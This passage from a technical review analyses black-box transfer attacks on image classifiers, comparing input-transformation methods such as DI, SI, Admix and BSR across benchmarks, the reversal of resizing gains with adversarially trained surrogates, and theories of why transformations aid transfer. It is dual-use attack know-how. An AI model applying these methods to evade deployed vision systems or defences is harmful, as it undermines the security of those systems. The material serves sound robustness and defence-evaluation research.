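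Li and colleagues also used a non-standard version of TI, shifting the image at random by up to 3 pixels in each direction, because this worked better than smoothing the gradient with a 7×7 Gaussian kernel. This partly supplies the missing test of whether real shifts work as well as the convolution that approximates them, but it doesn't cover defended targets.

### Newer surrogates and stronger baselines

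The effect of adding SI to the best combination depends heavily on the surrogate, as the next table shows for five of the ten.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | Best combination | Best combination with SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 6.3% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 4.5% | 47.0% | 56.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 11.7% | 66.4% | 67.5% |
| ViT-B | 9.7% | 67.3% | 63.3% |

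SI lowers the success rate with seven of the ten surrogates and raises it with three. For example, the rate falls by 7 points with ResNet-50 and rises by 9 with EfficientNetV2-M. Li and colleagues suspect that SI and patch dropping together change the image too much for the surrogate to process it normally. If so, surrogates differ a lot in how much an image can change before this happens, and a ranking from one surrogate may not hold for another.

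The best surrogate also depends on the attack. It is ResNet-50 for plain I-FGSM and ViT-B for the best combination. On 15 further targets, ViT-B reached 57.9%, ResNet-50 47.6% and Inception-v3 30.3%. Many of the standard comparisons between input transformations use Inception-v3, a surrogate that a well-informed attacker would probably avoid.

A strong baseline can also make a method's advantage disappear. Li and colleagues tested attacks that distort the surrogate's internal features instead of raising the usual loss. With I-FGSM as the baseline, two of these attacks raised the average success rate from 8.4%, FIA to 19.9% and NAA to 27.4%. With the best combination as the baseline, NAA made practically no difference (57.4% against 57.6%), and FIA lowered the rate to 45.9%.

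The benchmark also compares variance tuning with a simple attack that uses the same random noise and the same number of gradient evaluations but omits the correction to the gradient. The simple attack transferred better on average. Two other attacks that average many gradients also did worse than simple baselines that used the same amount of computation. Li and colleagues conclude that averaging over altered inputs may matter more in these attacks than the mechanisms their developers proposed.

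This weakens one argument for SSA, that it outperforms variance tuning with about the same amount of computation. If variance tuning uses its gradient evaluations poorly, DI with 20 copies would have been a harder test.

### Undefended targets in the 2026 benchmark

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is broader but doesn't equalise the number of copies. Its common settings are ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM as the base attack, the usual budget, ten steps and 224 × 224 pixel images. Each attack has its own hyperparameters.

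One of the eight normally trained models is the surrogate, and the other seven are unseen targets. Three of the targets are convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four are vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The table gives averages over these seven targets for the best and worst transformations, with some others for comparison.

| Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | All seven |
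|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| L2T | 93.3% | 79.6% | 85.5% |
| BSR | 94.4% | 77.1% | 84.5% |
| DeCoWA | 96.9% | 70.5% | 81.8% |
| SIA | 90.0% | 74.2% | 81.0% |
| DEM | 91.1% | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| SSA | 86.1% | 67.8% | 75.6% |
| Admix | 75.1% | 50.6% | 61.1% |
| DI | 64.8% | 40.5% | 50.9% |
| SI | 62.2% | 38.3% | 48.5% |
| MaskBlock | 55.3% | 28.3% | 39.9% |
| ATTA | 50.5% | 27.8% | 37.5% |
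| LPM | 51.3% | 25.7% | 36.7% |
| *MI-FGSM, no transformation* | 49.6% | 22.8% | 34.3% |
| TI | 47.9% | 18.5% | 31.1% |

MaskBlock hides one diagonal block of the image at a time, and LPM searches for a mask that covers the regions only the surrogate relies on.

DI ranks 14th of the 19 transformations, but DEM's result reconciles this with the findings of Zhao and colleagues. DEM averages gradients over several copies, each resized by a different factor and padded. It appears to be the version of DI by Zou and colleagues that combines five sizes at every step. DEM beats DI by 25 points and Admix by 15, and it is level with SSA. If it uses five copies here too, it needs a third of Admix's gradient evaluations and a quarter of SSA's. DEM also uses a wider range of sizes than DI, so the 25 points come from some mixture of extra copies and stronger resizing.

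Wang and colleagues note that several transformations don't outperform DEM despite using many copies, which they attribute to a failure to test against the relevant baselines. They also consider it unfair that some papers compare a new transformation with attacks that change only the optimiser, since transformations often outperform those attacks anyway. Their table supports this complaint, as variance tuning with momentum averages 54.6% on the seven unseen targets, less than 4 points above DI, though it normally needs about 20 times as many gradient evaluations.

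Ranking every attack at its own settings only partly solves the problem of unequal computation. BSR leads DEM by 8 points but probably uses four times as many copies, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the lead comes from shuffling and how much from averaging. OPS leads DEM by 20 points, which may be too much for averaging alone to explain, even for a search method that uses a lot of computation.

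### Where the three evaluations disagree

The number of copies probably explains most of the disagreement about DI and Admix. Zhao and colleagues found DI well ahead when both used the same number, whereas Admix leads by 10 points in the 2026 benchmark, where it presumably uses 15 copies and DI uses one. Zhao and colleagues also removed the scaled copies from Admix, which could explain some of the difference.

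TI's rank depends on which method the name refers to. It often ranks second in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which shift the image by up to 2 pixels, but ranks last in the 2026 benchmark, which smooths the gradient with a kernel. Both results fit Li and colleagues' finding that shifting the image works better than smoothing the gradient. The ranking also leaves out defended targets, where the kernel is most useful.

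Step counts are harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks that add only momentum to the basic method stop improving within ten steps, and that more steps can make them worse. L2T improves with more steps, while SSA gets slightly worse. The 2026 benchmark's ten-step limit therefore suits some attacks better than others, and a limit of 100 would too.

None of these causes explains why two studies disagree about SI and DI. In the 2026 benchmark, SI is slightly behind DI, although it normally uses five times as many gradient evaluations. Wang, Ying and colleagues found SI 30 points ahead. Both studies used the same surrogate architecture and about ten steps of MI-FGSM as the base attack. The vision transformers in the benchmark aren't responsible, because the two attacks are about level on VGG-16 there (71.0% for DI and 70.2% for SI). The reason could be different pretrained weights,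 image sizes or implementations, but none of the papers tests this.

### What a fair test must hold fixed

Comparisons should above all hold constant the total number of gradient evaluations, which is the number of steps multiplied by the number of copies per step. Fixing only the number of copies can still favour attacks that suit a particular number of steps. It would be better to give each attack the same total, say 200, and allow any split between steps and copies, such as 10 steps with 20 copies or 100 steps with two. Comparisons should also report running time, because rendering, style transfer and cosine transforms add computation that isn't included in the number of gradient evaluations.

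The other conditions follow from the problems above:

- **Base attack.** Every method needs the same loss, momentum and added components. If one attack includes SI's scaled copies, its rival should have them too, or neither should.
- **Tuning.** Each method should get the same amount of tuning, including DI's resizing range, on images and models that the final test doesn't use. Li and colleagues partly did this for the feature-based attacks, with 500 separate images and 15 additional targets, but they kept the default settings for the input transformations.
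- **Surrogates and targets.** All attacks should use the same pretrained weights, and the test should cover several surrogates, because even the sign of SI's effect changes between them.
- **Images.** Every target should classify the clean images correctly, so that existing errors don't count as successes.
- **Preprocessing.** Targets should resize and crop images as they would in use. When Li and colleagues restored these steps, the average success rate of I-FGSM from ResNet-50 fell from 13.8% to 12.2%.
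- **Visibility.** Zhao and colleagues found that almost all transfer attacks were easier to notice than plain PGD by five measures of image quality, so a test should report such measures alongside the success rate.

Even with all this fixed, comparing attacks at a single total number of gradient evaluations may not give a general ranking. A transformation that needs many copies to work well could rank below another at 10 evaluations but above it at 200. Plotting each attack's success against the total would show where the ranking changes and which attacks have stopped improving or begun to overfit.

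## Resizing with adversarially trained surrogates

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, adding SI helped with some surrogates and hurt with others. DI also has mixed effects, and their cause is easier to identify. Jiang and Chen report in *The Scissors Effect* that DI improves transfer from normally trained surrogates but often worsens it from adversarially trained ("robust") ones. As DI's transformation probability p rises, the two success rates move in opposite directions, like scissor blades. The model card for the networks trained for the study lists the paper as published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

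### One attack, two kinds of surrogate

Jiang and Chen varied only the surrogate and p. In every run they used MI-FGSM with ten steps of size 2 and the usual budget of 16. Their version of DI shrinks the image by up to 10% and pads it back to its normal size.

The main comparison uses two ResNet-50 surrogates, one normally trained and one adversarially trained with a budget of 4. The four targets are normally trained networks with other architectures. The table gives success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images, averaged over five random seeds, with p = 1 for DI.

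| Target | Normal surrogate | Normal, with DI | Robust surrogate | Robust, with DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9% | 66.5% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B | 34.9% | 49.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| Swin-B | 40.9% | 54.1% | 68.6% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 50.7% |
| *Average* | 44.0% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 65.7% |

DI adds 14.6 points with the normal surrogate and subtracts 10.3 with the robust one. The robust surrogate still does better when both use DI, but by a smaller margin.

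These rates include images that the targets misclassify without an attack. When Jiang and Chen excluded those images, DI raised the average from 31.2% to 49.2% with the normal surrogate and lowered it from 70.5% to 58.2% with the robust one, so existing errors don't explain the reversal. Both rates changed steadily as p rose from 0 to 1, so no intermediate value was best for either surrogate.

They also added DI to ten attacks, including Admix, SSA, SIA and BSR, with Swin-B as the target. DI lowered all ten success rates by 0.6 to 15.6 points with the robust surrogate, and raised nine of them by at most 1.9 points with the normal one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the attacks share images and much of their design. By the paper's estimate, they are equivalent to only four or five independent attacks.

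The baseline results in this test are also odd. With the normal surrogate, BSR succeeded 25.5% of the time and MI-FGSM 23.9%, although BSR fooled vision transformers more than three times as often as MI-FGSM in the 2026 benchmark. DI added only 0.2 points to MI-FGSM, compared with 13.2 points on the same target in the main experiment. Jiang and Chen used a different code library for this test and warn against comparing the two sets of rates. Differences this large suggest that some of the attacks were weaker than they should have been.

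### Smaller images and robust targets

The effect is much smaller on CIFAR-10. With p = 0.5, DI raised the success rate by 2 to 4 points with four normally trained surrogates and lowered it by about 4 points with two robust ones. On CIFAR-100, DI changed the success rate by less than 1.5 points with each of seven surrogates, and the rate rose slightly with four of the six robust ones.

Image size may explain part of this, since a 32-pixel image has less detail for resizing to distort. But size can't explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size. The CIFAR-100 targets were all adversarially trained, which could matter more. On CIFAR-10, DI lowered one robust surrogate's results by 6.8 points against a normally trained VGG-16 but didn't lower them against a robust target.

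Stronger resizing can also hurt normally trained surrogates. When Jiang and Chen let DI shrink CIFAR-10 images by up to 40%, it lowered the success rate with all four normal surrogates, by 6.9 points on average. The *Scissors Effect* model card lists random shifts and flips in these networks' training, but not resizing. Training without resizing may have left them less tolerant of shrunken images.

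### A little robustness

A small amount of adversarial training can make a surrogate much better. Jiang and Chen compared ResNet-50 surrogates that differ only in their training budget, the largest change to each pixel value allowed in the training perturbations. The experiment used 500 images and three seeds.

| Training budget (of 255) | Swin-B | Swin-B, with DI | ViT-B | ViT-B, with DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
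| 0 (normal training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | 34.4% | 50.4% |
| 0.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 86.0% | 79.1% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 65.9% | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 51.3% | 78.8% | 71.4% |
| 8 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 62.6% | 52.9% |

Training the surrogate against changes of half a brightness level more than doubles this attack's success rate, adding 47 percentage points on Swin-B and 57 on ViT-B. With the normal surrogate, DI adds 13 and 16 points.

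The training budget at which DI becomes harmful depends on the target. Against Swin-B, DI already causes a drop of 5.5 points at a training budget of 0.5, but against ViT-B it has no clear effect until the budget reaches 2.

The peak at low budgets agrees with earlier work. Jiang and Chen credit Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) with finding that slightly robust surrogates are better for targeted transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) attributes the peak to two opposing changes. As the training budget grows, the surrogate becomes smoother, which helps transfer, but its gradients become less similar to those of other models, which hurts transfer.

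The ResNet-50 measurements fit this account. About 50% of the normal surrogate's gradient, measured by squared length, stays the same under tiny random changes to the image. The share is 99% at a training budget of 0.5 and doesn't rise at larger budgets, while similarity to other models presumably keeps falling.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear correlation between a model's robustness and its value as a surrogate among 68 defended CIFAR-10 models, with coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5. This result is still compatible with the peak, because comparing only defended models leaves out the jump from no robustness to a little, and a relation that rises and then falls can have a correlation near zero.

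### Resizing or shifting

Jiang and Chen separated the effect of DI's resizing from that of the shifting caused by its random padding by testing each alone, both together and neither. Shifting a shrunken image depends on the space that shrinking leaves, so they used a version of DI that enlarges the image for this experiment. The table shows averages over two normal and four robust surrogates, each tested on three targets.

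| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing | Shifting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.3% | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Robust | 73.5% | 64.0% | 71.4% | 61.5% |

With robust surrogates, resizing loses 9.7 points on average and shifting loses 2.3. With normal surrogates, shifting helps more than resizing, and shifting alone gains 9.8 points, compared with 12.9 for both together. Shifting alone could therefore be a good default for an attacker who doesn't know whether a surrogate is robust.

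In the same experiment, robust surrogates lost 14.2 points with DI's full enlarging version and 9.1 with its shrinking version. In a separate test, replacing the usual bilinear interpolation with bicubic, which keeps more fine detail, roughly halved the loss, from 10.4 points to 5.1.

Jiang and Chen limit their claim to resizing, but other transformations may also reduce transfer from robust surrogates. TI lowered the success rate from 67.6% to 49.2% with the robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Swin-B as the target. Resizing could account for part of that drop if Jiang and Chen used the TI attack in Torchattacks, which applies DI by default.

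SSA may be another example. With 20 copies per step, it fooled Swin-B 73.8% of the time using the normal surrogate and 54.1% using the robust one. MI-FGSM without a transformation reached about 41% and 68%, respectively, in other tests with the same number of images. If those tests are comparable, SSA raises the normal surrogate's success rate and lowers the robust one's enough to make the normal surrogate the better choice. The robust surrogate's lead in the main experiment may therefore depend on using a fairly weak attack.

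### Noise and displacement

Jiang and Chen propose that averaging over resized copies in DI removes noise from the gradient, but that resizing also displaces the part of the gradient that transfers. The benefit can outweigh the harm for normally trained surrogates because their gradients are noisy, but robust surrogates usually have little noise to remove.

Their model treats the gradient as a signal that transfers plus random noise. Let ρ be the squared length of the signal divided by that of the noise. Let c be the cosine of the angle by which resizing turns the signal, and let b be the factor by which resizing and averaging multiply the noise-to-signal ratio. The alignment of the attack with the original signal, where 1 is perfect, is then

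$$A_{\text{no DI}} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{DI}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+b/\rho}}$$

If b < c² < 1, DI helps exactly when

$$\rho < \frac{c^2-b}{1-c^2}$$

The paper's simulation uses c ≈ 0.95 and b ≈ 0.07, which put the threshold near 8.5. The normal ResNet-50 has a measured ρ of about 1, so DI would raise its alignment from 0.71 to 0.92. The robust ResNet-50 has a ρ of about 37, so DI would lower its alignment from 0.99 to 0.95.

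To test the idea, Jiang and Chen averaged the gradients of 20 DI copies and divided the variance of this average by that of a single ordinary gradient. The ratio was between 0.04 and 0.52 for six normal surrogates, so averaging removed noise. It was between 1.4 and 134 for eight of nine robust surrogates, so DI's random changes added more variation than averaging removed. The distance between the averaged and ordinary gradients was similar in the two groups, at 98% of the gradient's length for normal surrogates and 85% for robust ones.

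Removing noise also moves the gradient, so the similar distances don't mean that resizing displaces the signal equally in both groups. In the model, removing all the noise from the normal ResNet-50's gradient would move it by 71% of its length without changing the signal's direction. Resizing therefore probably displaces the signal less in normal surrogates, which would be another reason DI suits them.

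Differences among the robust surrogates partly support the account. If there is almost no noise, the harm should depend mainly on the displacement. The three robust surrogates with the smallest distances (59% to 71%) lost 4.5 to 6.1 points on Swin-B, while the robust ResNet-50 from the main experiment, with a distance of 92%, lost 12.3. But the surrogate with a training budget of 0.5 lost only 5.5 points despite a distance of 103%.

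Jiang and Chen call the account a possible mechanism, not a proven one, and give several reasons:

- The model treats resizing as a fixed linear operation on the gradient. On real surrogates, the error of this approximation is larger than the gradient itself.
- A threshold calculated from measured values predicted the direction of DI's effect on only two of seven new surrogates.
- The variance measurements average 20 copies, while DI uses one copy per step.
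- The surrogate with a training budget of 8 has noisy gradients, and averaging removes most of the noise. DI should help it but costs it 6.6 points on Swin-B.
- They expected SSA to make gradients more stable, which would have explained why adding DI to SSA did so much harm. They recorded this prediction in advance, and the measurements showed the opposite.

### A rule for switching DI off

Local gradient consistency (LGC) measures how stable a surrogate's gradient is when the image changes very slightly:

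$$\mathrm{LGC}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(\nabla_x J(f(x),y),\; \nabla_x J(f(x+\xi_k),y)\big)$$

Each ξ randomly changes every pixel value by up to one brightness level, and K is 5. A value near 1 means the gradient keeps almost the same direction. Normal ImageNet surrogates scored between 0.36 and 0.90, and all but one of the robust ones scored at least 0.98.

Jiang and Chen turned this into a rule that averages LGC over a small set of images, switches DI off if the average is above 0.92, and otherwise sets p to 0.8. They fixed all the settings and recorded predictions for seven new ImageNet surrogates before running the attacks.

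The rule predicted the right direction for all seven surrogates. DI added 10 to 23 points with the five normal surrogates but subtracted only 2.2 and 0.8 points with the two robust ones, and the 0.8-point loss could be due to chance. The test therefore adds much more evidence that DI helps with normal surrogates than that it hurts with robust ones.

The rule fails in several cases:

- It leaves DI on for the surrogate with a training budget of 8, whose LGC is only 0.80.
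- On CIFAR-10, the threshold falls within the range of the normal surrogates. The rule switches DI off for VGG-16, which would have gained 3 points on a normally trained target.
- On CIFAR-100, it is right for only three of seven surrogates, although the effects there are close to zero.
- Applying the rule to each image separately costs 7.4 points with ViT-B and 6.4 with ConvNeXt-B, compared with leaving DI on.

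Knowing whether a surrogate is adversarially trained works as well as LGC. Across 27 combinations of model and dataset, each was right 21 times. LGC could still be useful for a downloaded model of unknown origin, but Jiang and Chen didn't test that case.

### Consequences for testing defences

Jiang and Chen warn that a researcher who tests a defence with a robust surrogate and leaves DI on may underestimate the attack and so overestimate the defence. The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence that this happens with adversarially trained targets. The large losses on ImageNet all occurred on normally trained targets. When both surrogate and target were robust, DI made no difference in one CIFAR-10 pair and very little on CIFAR-100.

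This gap matters because robust surrogates are especially useful against adversarially trained targets, as in Zhao and colleagues' evaluation. The warning may apply better to defences that clean the input before passing it to a normally trained classifier, since that classifier resembles the ImageNet targets. For any defence, running the attack with and without DI and reporting the stronger result removes the need to predict which is better.

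## Why transforming the input helps transfer

Attacks that resize, dim, mix, recolour or shuffle an image all improve transfer, although the changes have little in common. The table shows what each attack changes, whether a normally trained surrogate still recognises a clean image after the change, and how the attack uses the result.

| Method | What it alters | Does the surrogate still recognise the image? | How it uses the change |
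|---|---|---|---|
| DI | Size and position | Nearly always (97.3% in the version built as a defence) | One random copy per step |
| TI | Only the gradient | Doesn't apply, as the image stays the same | Filters one gradient |
| SI | Intensity | Mostly, though the faintest copy is outside the range of stable loss | Averages five fixed copies |
| Admix | Content and intensity | Probably, since the original image dominates | Averages 15 copies |
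| SSA | Frequencies | Probably, since mainly the colours change | Averages 20 random copies |
| SIA | Each block separately | Probably, since the blocks stay in place | Averages 20 random copies |
| BSR | Order and angle of blocks | 86.8% of copies | Averages 20 random copies |
| STM | Texture and colour | 88.2% of copies | Averages 20 random copies |

A general explanation has to cover TI, which makes no copies, and DI, which makes only one per step.

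### Copies as extra models

According to the model augmentation account, one surrogate applied to several transformed copies of an input acts like several models. To explain how these "models" could differ, Liu and colleagues split the surrogate into its early layers h and the remaining layers g, so that copy i passes through g(h(T_i(x))). The same parameters process every copy, so the "models" can differ only in the early features h(T_i(x)). Two copies that look different but produce nearly the same early features will give nearly the same gradient.

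The most direct test would be to check whether gradients at two copies on one surrogate differ as much as gradients from two separately trained networks. Liu and colleagues measured something related. For each copy, they recorded how far the transformation moved the early features of ResNet-18 and of the vision transformer ViT-B:

$$\Delta_i = h(T_i(x)) - h(x)$$

Liu and colleagues then computed the distance between every pair of these changes within each network and compared the two sets of distances. If copies 1 and 2 have similar effects on ResNet-18 but very different effects on ViT-B, the gap between the networks grows. They report that their attack, FRO, reduces this gap. A small gap means that two networks react similarly to a transformation, but not that a transformed surrogate behaves like another network, and they acknowledge that a small gap isn't sufficient for transfer.

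Their success rates are a better test. If 21 copies could replace 21 different models, the surrogate's architecture should matter much less. The table shows average success rates over the same five convolutional and four transformer-based targets, with 21 copies per step.

| Attack | Surrogate | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 68.0% |
| SIA | ViT-B | 79.8% | 89.1% |
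| FRO | ResNet-18 | 96.5% | 83.8% |
| FRO | ViT-B | 84.0% | 88.5% |

Switching SIA's surrogate from ResNet-18 to ViT-B raises attack success on transformers by 21 points and lowers it on convolutional networks by 13, so neither surrogate is better against both groups. FRO reduces the difference on transformers to about five points but leaves the difference on convolutional networks almost unchanged. Perturbations computed from transformed copies of the input therefore still depend substantially on the surrogate's architecture.

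In Lin and colleagues' tests, using four surrogate models instead of one raised SI-NI-TI-DIM's success rate on defended targets by 40 percentage points, even though the attack made five copies of each image in both cases. Copies therefore seem to be a weak substitute for additional surrogates. Model augmentation also can't explain why TI helps, because TI computes its gradient on a single unaltered image.

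### Averaging out noise

Another explanation is that part of the surrogate's gradient is noise, and averaging over copies removes it. It helps to split the gradient at copy i into three parts:

$$g_i = s + m + e_i, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i = s + m + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

Here s is the part that also works on other models, m is specific to the surrogate but the same at every copy, and e_i changes from copy to copy. Averaging over copies shrinks only e_i. This would explain why gains level off at around 20 copies and why extra surrogates still help, since only adding other models can reduce m.

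If transformations helped transfer only by removing noise, plain random noise should work as well as a carefully designed transformation. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, tested an attack that adds Gaussian noise to the image and averages the gradients. The table shows averages over the same seven unseen, normally trained targets for both surrogates, including one close relative of each surrogate (ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201).

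| Attack, 100 steps | From ResNet-34 | From DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| Momentum | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Noise averaging | 70.2% | 82.6% |
| Interaction penalty | 68.8% | 74.0% |

Noise averaging adds 27 to 30 points to the plain attack and easily beats momentum. The last row is Xin Wang and colleagues' own method. The comparison fixes the number of steps, not the number of gradient evaluations, so it favours attacks that compute several gradients per step.

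In a later ablation, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*) ran MI-FGSM with 20 noisy copies of the image per step. The noise apparently changed each pixel value by up to 48 levels, three times the perturbation budget. The next table compares their result with those of Zhou and colleagues, who also used 20 copies and Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Copies | ViT-B | IncRes-v2ens |
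|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| SSA | 39.2% | 35.7% |
| SIA | 46.4% | 36.9% |
| BSR | 47.0% | 29.3% |
| SID | 58.1% | 52.8% |

The rows come from different papers, so small differences between them mean little. Still, noise does about as well as SIA and BSR on the transformer and no worse on the defended target, which is surprising for a method that involves no design.

Noise does less well in tests within a single paper. Zhao and colleagues found that DI beat noise with 1, 5 and 20 copies, and Ge and colleagues found that noise of up to 32 levels did much worse than style transfer. Differences in noise strength may explain part of the disagreement. Overall, averaging seems to account for a large share of the gains, and the choice of transformation adds to them.

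The three-part split suggests why the choice of transformation matters. A quirk that appears in every noisy copy of an image may disappear when the image is resized, so a stronger or more varied transformation may turn some of m into e, which the attack can average away. This also fits the bias-variance account of DI, in which resizing removes noise but displaces the useful signal.

Averaging explains TI better than model augmentation does, because TI blurs the gradient, which averages it over neighbouring pixels. DI without momentum is harder to explain by averaging, since it uses one copy per step and keeps no record of earlier gradients, yet it more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate on Inception-v4. Successive steps add up in the image, so some averaging remains, but probably less than in the other attacks.

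### Flat maxima

Suppose the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted. An adversarial image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may then miss the target's peak, while one on a broad plateau probably still has a high loss on the target. On this view, input transformations help because they lead the attack to flatter maxima.

This is hard to separate from noise averaging. For small Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ, the average loss is approximately

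$$\mathbb{E}[J(x+\eta)] \approx J(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its trace tr(H) measures the total curvature. The curvature is negative at a peak, and more negative the narrower the peak, so maximising the average loss already favours flatter peaks.

Zhixuan Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flatness. In terms of the surrogate's loss J, with B for the neighbourhood of radius R around the adversarial image, they are

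$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x'\in B}\big(J(x^{adv}) - J(x')\big), \qquad \Psi_1 = R\,\max_{x'\in B}\|\nabla J(x')\|_2$$

Zeroth-order flatness, Ψ₀, is the largest drop in loss nearby, and first-order flatness, Ψ₁, depends on the steepest slope nearby. Small values mean the loss surface is flat. RAP is designed to make Ψ₀ small, and PGN is designed to make Ψ₁ small. Zhang and colleagues argue that both attacks can reach points that look flat locally but have sharp changes in loss close by, a problem they call deceptive flatness. Their attack uses a weighted average of the two measures, Ψ.

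They also prove a bound on the target's loss, assuming that the objective is twice differentiable:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\in B}\big[J_{target}(x')\big] \;\ge\; J_{surrogate}(x^{adv}) - \Psi - D$$

D measures how much the surrogate and target models' losses can differ in the neighbourhood. The bound is weaker evidence that flatness helps transfer than it looks, because it concerns the average loss over neighbouring images, and the attacker submits only one image. If D is the largest difference between the two losses anywhere in the neighbourhood, then J_target(x^adv) ≥ J_surrogate(x^adv) − D holds without any flatness term. D is also unknown and may be large enough to make the bound useless.

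The experiments give mixed support. The table shows results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The totals for RAP and PGN are estimates based on their settings.

| Attack | Total gradient evaluations | ResNet-101 | ViT-B | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise averaging | 200 | 75.5% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| RAP | about 3,400 | 76.7% | 23.7% | 8.3% |
| PGN | about 400 | 81.6% | 50.7% | 46.2% |
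| Both kinds of flatness | 800 | 87.2% | 54.3% | 48.6% |

RAP searches for the nearby point with the lowest loss and raises the loss there. It still does much worse than plain noise on ViT-B and IncRes-v2ens, so aiming for flatness doesn't guarantee transfer. The reason could be deceptive flatness or RAP's 400 steps, which give it more opportunity to overfit.

The gains in the last row probably owe little to the flatness term. For each neighbour, the attack computes four gradients, g₀ to g₃, at slightly different points and combines them as

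$$g_0+g_1+g_2+g_3 + \lambda\big(\beta(g_1-g_0) + (1-\beta)(g_3-g_2)\big)$$

The published settings are β = 0.5 and λ = αβ, with a step size α of 1.6/255. This makes λ about 0.003, so the four gradients have weights of 0.998, 1.002, 0.998 and 1.002. The flatness term changes the weights by less than 0.2%, so the attack is practically an unweighted sum of four gradients. Some of the extra points lie in the direction of lower loss, so raising the loss there may still flatten the surface. But noise averaging with 80 neighbours per step would be a fairer baseline than noise averaging with 20.

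Zhang and colleagues also don't measure whether flatter adversarial images transfer better. They plot the loss around a few images along two random directions, and the surfaces for their attack look flatter. But two directions out of 268,203 reveal little about the largest nearby drop in loss, which Ψ₀ measures.

Several input-transformation attacks keep the loss high at particular distant images rather than everywhere nearby, so flatness in a small neighbourhood also doesn't describe them. Halving the intensity can change a bright pixel by 127 levels, and shuffling blocks can change it by even more. TI computes no gradients at neighbouring images, so any effect it has on flatness must be indirect.

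### Interactions between pixels

Xin Wang and colleagues propose that perturbations transfer badly when their effect depends heavily on their parts acting together. Suppose perturbing region A alone raises the surrogate's loss by 1, perturbing region B alone raises it by 1, and perturbing both raises it by 5. The interaction between the regions is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. A perturbation with such a large interaction may exploit a peculiarity of the surrogate.

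With more regions, the interaction between i and j is an average over subsets S of the others:

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

Here v(S) is the attack's effect on the surrogate when only the regions in S keep their perturbation.

The follow-up paper, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), shows that if the loss is quadratic with Hessian H, the interactions in a perturbation δ add up to δᵀHδ, the curvature of the loss along δ. Low interaction therefore means the loss rises almost linearly, with each pixel contributing separately.

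The result may explain why I-FGSM transfers worse than FGSM. In a direction where the loss has curvature c, a single step of size b moves the image by b per unit of gradient, while many tiny steps with the same total size move it by (e^{bc} − 1)/c. With b = 2, both move it by 2 when c = 0, but when c = 1 the single step still moves it by 2 and the tiny steps move it by about 6.4. Iterating therefore stretches the perturbation along the surrogate's most curved directions, which increases the interactions.

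The proofs rely on strong assumptions. They ignore the sign and clip operations, approximate the loss as quadratic, and assume that the perturbation barely changes which units are active. For a ReLU network, this last assumption makes the class scores linear in the pixels, so all the curvature comes from the cross-entropy. The curvature is then never negative, so the loss has no isolated peaks. The interaction and flat-maxima accounts therefore describe different loss surfaces.

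#### Evidence from experiments

Both papers tested the idea on two ResNets and two DenseNets, transferring perturbations of equal Euclidean size from each family to the other. Attack settings that produced weaker interactions also produced better transfer. But each data point is an average over images for one setting, so something else that the settings changed could explain the correlation.

Penalising interactions directly is a stronger test. Xin Wang and colleagues divided the image into a 16×16 grid and subtracted the average interaction from the loss. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, this raised the average success rate from 43.7% to 68.8% (see the earlier table).

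But the penalty resembles an input transformation. The average interaction is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\Omega) - v(\Omega\setminus\{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\big]$$

where Ω is the set of all regions. Reducing it rewards perturbations that still work when one region is missing, or when only one is present. The attack therefore computes gradients on images with parts of the perturbation removed, much like the patch dropping in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Some of its gain may come from averaging over altered images. Plain noise averaging did slightly better from ResNet-34 and almost nine points better from DenseNet-121.

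#### Which methods it covers

Quanshi Zhang and colleagues argue that twelve methods, including momentum, noise averaging, RAP and the use of adversarially trained surrogates, reduce interactions. Some of their proofs cover only two classes, and for a few methods they argue only by analogy with dropout. Most of their arguments compare a method with the plain iterative attack, so they can't be used to predict which method transfers best.

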